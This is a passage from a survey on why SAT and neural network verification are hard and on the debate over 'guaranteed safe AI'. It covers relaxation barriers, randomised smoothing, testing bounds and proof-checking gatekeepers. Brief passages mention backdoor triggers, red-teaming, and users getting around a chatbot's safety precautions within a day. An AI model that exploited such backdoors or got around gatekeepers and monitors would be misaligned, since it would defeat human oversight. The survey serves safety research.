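A formula has community structure when its variables form groups with many links inside each group and few between them. Newsham, Ganesh and colleagues (2014) found in *Impact of Community Structure on SAT Solver Performance* that this structure predicted solving times on industrial formulas better than the numbers of variables and clauses did. This is an empirical correlation with no corresponding theorem. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) proved in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that SAT is still NP-hard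 for formulas with good community structure. For example, adding many small, separate, easy formulas to a hard one gives the whole formula excellent community structure but leaves the hard part unchanged.

Logic solvers and network verifiers also share techniques, such as learning from conflicts. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses conflicts across a series of queries that search for the largest radius at which a network is robust. If a combination of ReLU states is impossible in a large box, it is also impossible in every smaller box inside it, so the verifier can keep that conflict when it reduces the radius. This reuse is valid for any network, but the time it saves depends on how often the same conflicts recur.

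Research on what makes network verification easy is at an earlier stage. Besides the comparisons by Tjeng and colleagues, one relevant study is *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (2025), by Kaulen, König and Hoos. They trained a model to predict, while a verifier is running, whether it will finish before its time limit. Stopping the runs that were predicted to time out cut total running time by more than half, with about as many successful proofs. Verification time is therefore partly predictable, but these predictions don't explain what makes a query hard.

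### Trained models that remain hard

Neither training nor small regions reliably make verification easy. Widening the CNN-7 network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 improved its accuracy by less than 2 percentage points but more than doubled the share of undecided images, from 6.6% to 14.3%. The share proved robust fell by almost 6 points. Some of that loss may be due to the verifier rather than the network, since the undecided images could all be robust. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that certified training should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of relying on ever longer time limits to prove a few more images robust.

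Training against attacks can also make a model harder to check, as may have happened with the hardened ensemble of boosted trees that an exact solver couldn't finish checking in a day. The choice of arithmetic matters too. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* puts the practical limit for verifiers that assume exact arithmetic at a few million units. Verifiers that check a network's actual C code can handle only much smaller networks.

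The most common informal explanation is that training on natural data produces simple, smooth functions, whereas the networks in hardness proofs encode arbitrary logic. This is still a guess, because nobody has proved that standard training leads to networks with few necessary splits, and no experiment has separated the effect of the data from the effects of the network's design, the input region and the margin. Nobody has proved the opposite either, since Soltanalian's noise result doesn't cover typical trained networks.

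## What weaker guarantees offer for large models

When an exact verifier is too slow, other methods can still provide useful guarantees about a network. Each method is incomplete, gives only a probabilistic guarantee, or verifies a modified version of the network.

| Method | What it gives up | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation without splits | completeness | No allowed input breaks the rule. |
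| Random testing | certainty | With a stated confidence, the model fails on less than a given share of inputs drawn in the same way. |
| Randomised smoothing | certainty and the original model | With a stated confidence, a noise-averaged version of the model keeps its label within a given distance. |
| Attack search | any guarantee | This particular attack found no counterexample. |

### Why relaxing each ReLU separately leaves a gap

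Methods such as CROWN and α-CROWN are sound, and they run in polynomial time when they don't split the problem into cases. Unless P = NP, they must therefore sometimes answer "don't know" about a safe network. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows a limit on how tight the bounds from a large family of these methods can be.

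The tightest linear conditions that these methods can place on a single ReLU's output $y$ form the triangle from the mixed-integer encoding. Take a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1:

$$x_2 + \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$$

The true maximum is 1. The sum inside the ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so the upper side of the triangle is $y \le (x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ this allows $y = 0.5$, and so an output of 1.5. That point meets every condition in the relaxed problem, so no solver can prove a bound below 1.5 from the relaxed problem, however long it runs.

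Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They proved that it also applies to verifiers that search for the best multipliers in the dual problem. To measure its effect in practice, they computed the best bounds that any such method could give, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

The table gives their results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. The first column of results shows the percentage of test images that the network mislabels, either as they are or after an allowed change. The other columns show the percentage for which each method could not rule out such an error.

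| Training | Change per pixel | Known failures | Exact search, one-hour limit | Best relaxation | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| With a relaxation built in | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the ordinary network, at least 13% of the images are robust, but no method subject to the barrier can prove it. The gap nearly disappears for the network in the last row, because its training minimised a relaxed bound. Salman and colleagues note that the barrier is less of a problem for people who can choose how to train their network.

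### What multi-neuron methods add

The barrier applies to relaxations that treat a ReLU as a function of its incoming sum alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one ReLU at a time, but avoids the barrier by using the separate inputs that make up the sum. In the example, $\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$ is never more than $1 - x_2$, so adding $x_2$ gives an upper bound of exactly 1.

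Multi-neuron methods instead add conditions that link several ReLUs. In the tiny network whose two ReLUs compute $y_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $y_2 = \max(0, -x)$, separate triangles allow $y_1 = 0.5$ and $y_2 = 0$ at $x = 0$. A joint relaxation can include the equation $y_1 - y_2 = x$, which rules out those values. In practice these methods link only small groups of ReLUs. A perfect joint relaxation of a whole hidden layer would give exact answers for networks with one hidden layer, and verifying such networks is already NP-complete.

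With more layers, even a perfect relaxation of each layer isn't enough, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first hidden layer that computes

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ -x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \max(0,\ -x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5)$$

The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$. The input (−1, −1) gives $u = (2, 0)$, and (−1, 1) gives $u = (0, 2)$. A convex relaxation that contains both points must also contain their midpoint $u = (1, 1)$, where the output is 0. But no input produces $u = (1, 1)$, because $u_1 + u_2 = -2x_1 - 1 \le 1$ whenever both ReLUs are active, and the true minimum output is 1.

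Larger weights can make this gap arbitrarily wide, and relaxing any fixed number of layers together doesn't remove the problem in general. Mao and colleagues give two ways to make the bounds exact, either adding a polynomial number of ReLUs that leave the network's outputs unchanged or dividing up the input region. In the example, splitting on the two ReLUs in the first layer is enough. Exact verification is still NP-hard, so each method must have a step that is slow in the worst case unless P = NP.

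### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can start from any classifier $f$, but its guarantee applies to a smoothed classifier $g$ built from $f$, rather than to $f$ itself. To label an input $x$, $g$ runs $f$ on many copies of $x$, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added, and chooses the label that $f$ gives most often.

Suppose that $f$ gives the most common label with probability at least $p_A$, and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ then keeps its label for every change to $x$ whose straight-line length is less than

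$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}$ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so $R = 0.64$.

The proof works because an attacker who moves $x$ moves the cloud of noisy copies with it. For a small move, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the label frequencies can change only slightly. The worst case is an $f$ whose boundary between labels is flat and at right angles to the move. In the example, a move of 0.5 then lowers the share of the top label from 90% to 61%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about $f$.

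This argument does not depend on the size or design of $f$, because it only requires running $f$. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, when no other certified method could handle networks of the necessary size. The table shows the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, with and without a guarantee at the given radius.

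| Radius | Correct | Correct and guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 44% | 12% |

A radius of 1 allows a change of 255 brightness levels, the full range, in a single pixel, or of 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and if an attacker changes all of them equally, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about a third of one brightness level in each. These results are therefore not comparable with specifications that limit the change to each pixel.

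Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image. Each guarantee has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a set of 10,000 would contain at most ten errors on average. The sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the estimate shows only that $p_A$ is at least $0.001^{1/100000}$, or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of $3.8\sigma$. Reaching $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million copies.

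Smoothing doesn't contradict the hardness results, because it leaves open the original question about $f$, which may still have a counterexample very close to $x$. The guarantee is useful only if people use $g$, despite its lower accuracy and many runs per prediction.

### Testing and attack search

Random testing can bound how often a model fails. If the model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ independent random tests all pass is $(1 - p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% at about $3/p$ tests, so if that many tests all pass, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$.

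| Failure rate below | Clean tests for 95% confidence | For 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 6.9 million |

These numbers are the same for a network of any size, but they hold only if later inputs come from the same source as the tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The formula above gives only 63% confidence in that bound, and 95% would take three million miles without an intervention. Even then, the estimate could stop holding if other drivers got used to such cars and became more aggressive around them.

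A low failure rate is weak evidence of safety against an adversary, who doesn't choose inputs at random. For example, a backdoor might be triggered by one particular setting of nine pixels, each with 256 brightness levels. A billion tests with random values in those pixels would have about a 2 in 10 trillion chance of triggering it, but the attacker who planted it can do so on the first try.

Attack search is closer to what an adversary does, since it follows the network's gradients towards a failure, but not finding a failure doesn't prove that none exists. It can miss failures even on small networks. When Salman and colleagues tested a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 500 ReLUs, a strong attack found that 11.5% of test images were mislabelled or could be made so, while exact search showed that the figure was at least 14.4%. Cohen and colleagues point out that many published defences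 withstood the attacks their designers tried but were then broken by stronger ones.

People do much of this search by hand for language models, a practice developers call red-teaming. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and that users got around its safety precautions within a day.

### Transformers and language models

Proofs about the internals of transformers still cover only very small models. A language model with 3 billion parameters is about 40,000 times as large as the vision transformers in the 2026 verifier competition.

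Attention is part of the difficulty, because the softmax function turns scores into the weights of an average. Suppose that there are two positions, with values 0 and 1, and that each score can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The weight on the second position is

$$\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}$$

Bounding the numerator and denominator of this fraction separately gives an upper limit of 3.7, which is useless for a weight that can never exceed 1. The true maximum is 0.88, reached when $s_2$ is at the top of its range and $s_1$ is at the bottom. With more positions and fixed values, each score is again at one end of its range in the worst case, so a verifier can find the exact extremes without trying every combination. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) optimises the softmax exactly to tighten bounds for transformers. This removes one source of error, but bounds still loosen from layer to layer.

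The input region is also hard to define for text. If each of 20 words has five acceptable replacements, the sentence has $6^{20}$, or about $4 \times 10^{15}$, versions. A verifier can instead let the vector that represents each word move a small distance, but most points in such a region correspond to no word. In either case, the verifier usually checks only that a classifier keeps its label, which is a much narrower property than a rule such as "never give dangerous advice".

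Some methods check a language model's outputs instead of its internals. For a fixed prompt, the model assigns a probability to every next token, so a program can explore the tree of continuations and add up the probabilities of the answers that obey a rule and of those that break it. Suppose the complete answers found so far that obey the rule have a total probability of 0.90, and those that break it have a total of 0.02. The other 0.08 is unexplored, so the probability of breaking the rule is between 0.02 and 0.10. These bounds are certain and don't rely on random samples. The method works for any model that can be run, whatever its size, as long as a computer can recognise an answer that breaks the rule.

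*BEAVER* (2025) is a deterministic verifier for language models along these lines. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) checks outputs against logical formulas that can, for instance, limit the probability that a given event happens within 20 steps. But such a bound covers one prompt at a time, and an attacker can use a different prompt.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

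Dalrymple and colleagues think advanced AI needs much stronger guarantees than testing can give. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, a co-creator of Reluplex. They argue that AI systems that could do as much damage as a failing aircraft or nuclear plant should meet standards at least as strict, and that developers should have to show that their systems do. They compare AI with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

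The guaranteed safe AI proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result can be a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of harm.

Such a guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest accounting for the model's possible errors explicitly. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000, which is one reason to prove safety for short periods and then check again.

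### The objection from computational hardness

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about". Even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and treating its floating-point numbers as real numbers would make the conclusions irrelevant.

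Advocates largely accept this. Steve Omohundro, one of the 17 authors, agrees that direct verification of transformers is unlikely to be practical. In a comment on Nora Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro proposes leaving the network unverified and putting a gatekeeper between it and the world. The AI must supply a proof with each solution, and the gatekeeper lets the solution through only if the proof is correct. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one takes little computation, and a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code. The hardness results don't rule this out, because they concern what a network does on every allowed input, while the gatekeeper checks one output at a time.

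However, the AI may fail to find a proof for a safe action. A power grid or a moving car can't wait for one, so it needs a simpler backup controller. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller runs only as long as the backup could still bring the system to safety. The verifier then has to check only a couple of steps ahead.

Another reply is to replace the network with a program. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a toy case where an automated method extracted the algorithm a small network had learned for adding numbers. The researchers rewrote it as code and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit programs can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and an addition routine is weak evidence that they can.

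How well the gatekeeper works depends on how good AI becomes at writing proofs, and recent progress supports the advocates' case. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds a programme on these ideas, which Dalrymple initially led. ARIA had planned to pay for specialised AI systems that could use the programme's tools. According to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose models improved so quickly that it decided to expand the tools instead.

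### The objection that nobody can write the specification

The critics' other objection is that even if P = NP and verification were instant, someone would still have to define harm and describe how the world works in mathematical terms. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model and a specification only move the problem, because one then has to show that the model matches reality.

Andrew Dickson makes the same case through examples in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on such missions. To predict exactly whether a new virus would harm people, one would have to simulate a human body of 36 trillion cells over years, whereas the state of the art in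 2022 was simulating 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. Dickson thinks it isn't even clear whose minds one would have to model to prove that a chatbot won't misinform people.

Advocates reply that a world model can be rough as long as it errs on the side of caution. Ammann suggests checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it cross the membrane of a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect anyone, and there is no need to simulate a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Omohundro would avoid modelling the biology by having a safety board approve a list of DNA sequences and proving only that a synthesis machine makes nothing else. This specification is much easier to write, but the board has to judge which sequences are harmful, and the proof doesn't cover that judgement.

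Dickson also objects that advocates promise a failure rate of zero in the physical world. Agustín Martinez Suñe replies that the proposal requires only a quantifiable failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them.

These replies work best where people already understand the system well. Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and secure software instead. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite narrow, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but near-future general AI to argue that they are necessary. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the agenda "vaporware" and asks for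 a working demonstration.

The complaint is fair for chatbots and other open-ended systems, since no one has shown how to write a general specification of harm. It is weaker for software, where a rule such as "no input lets an attacker read this memory" is precise and valuable. The British programme is moving in that direction, and its first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.
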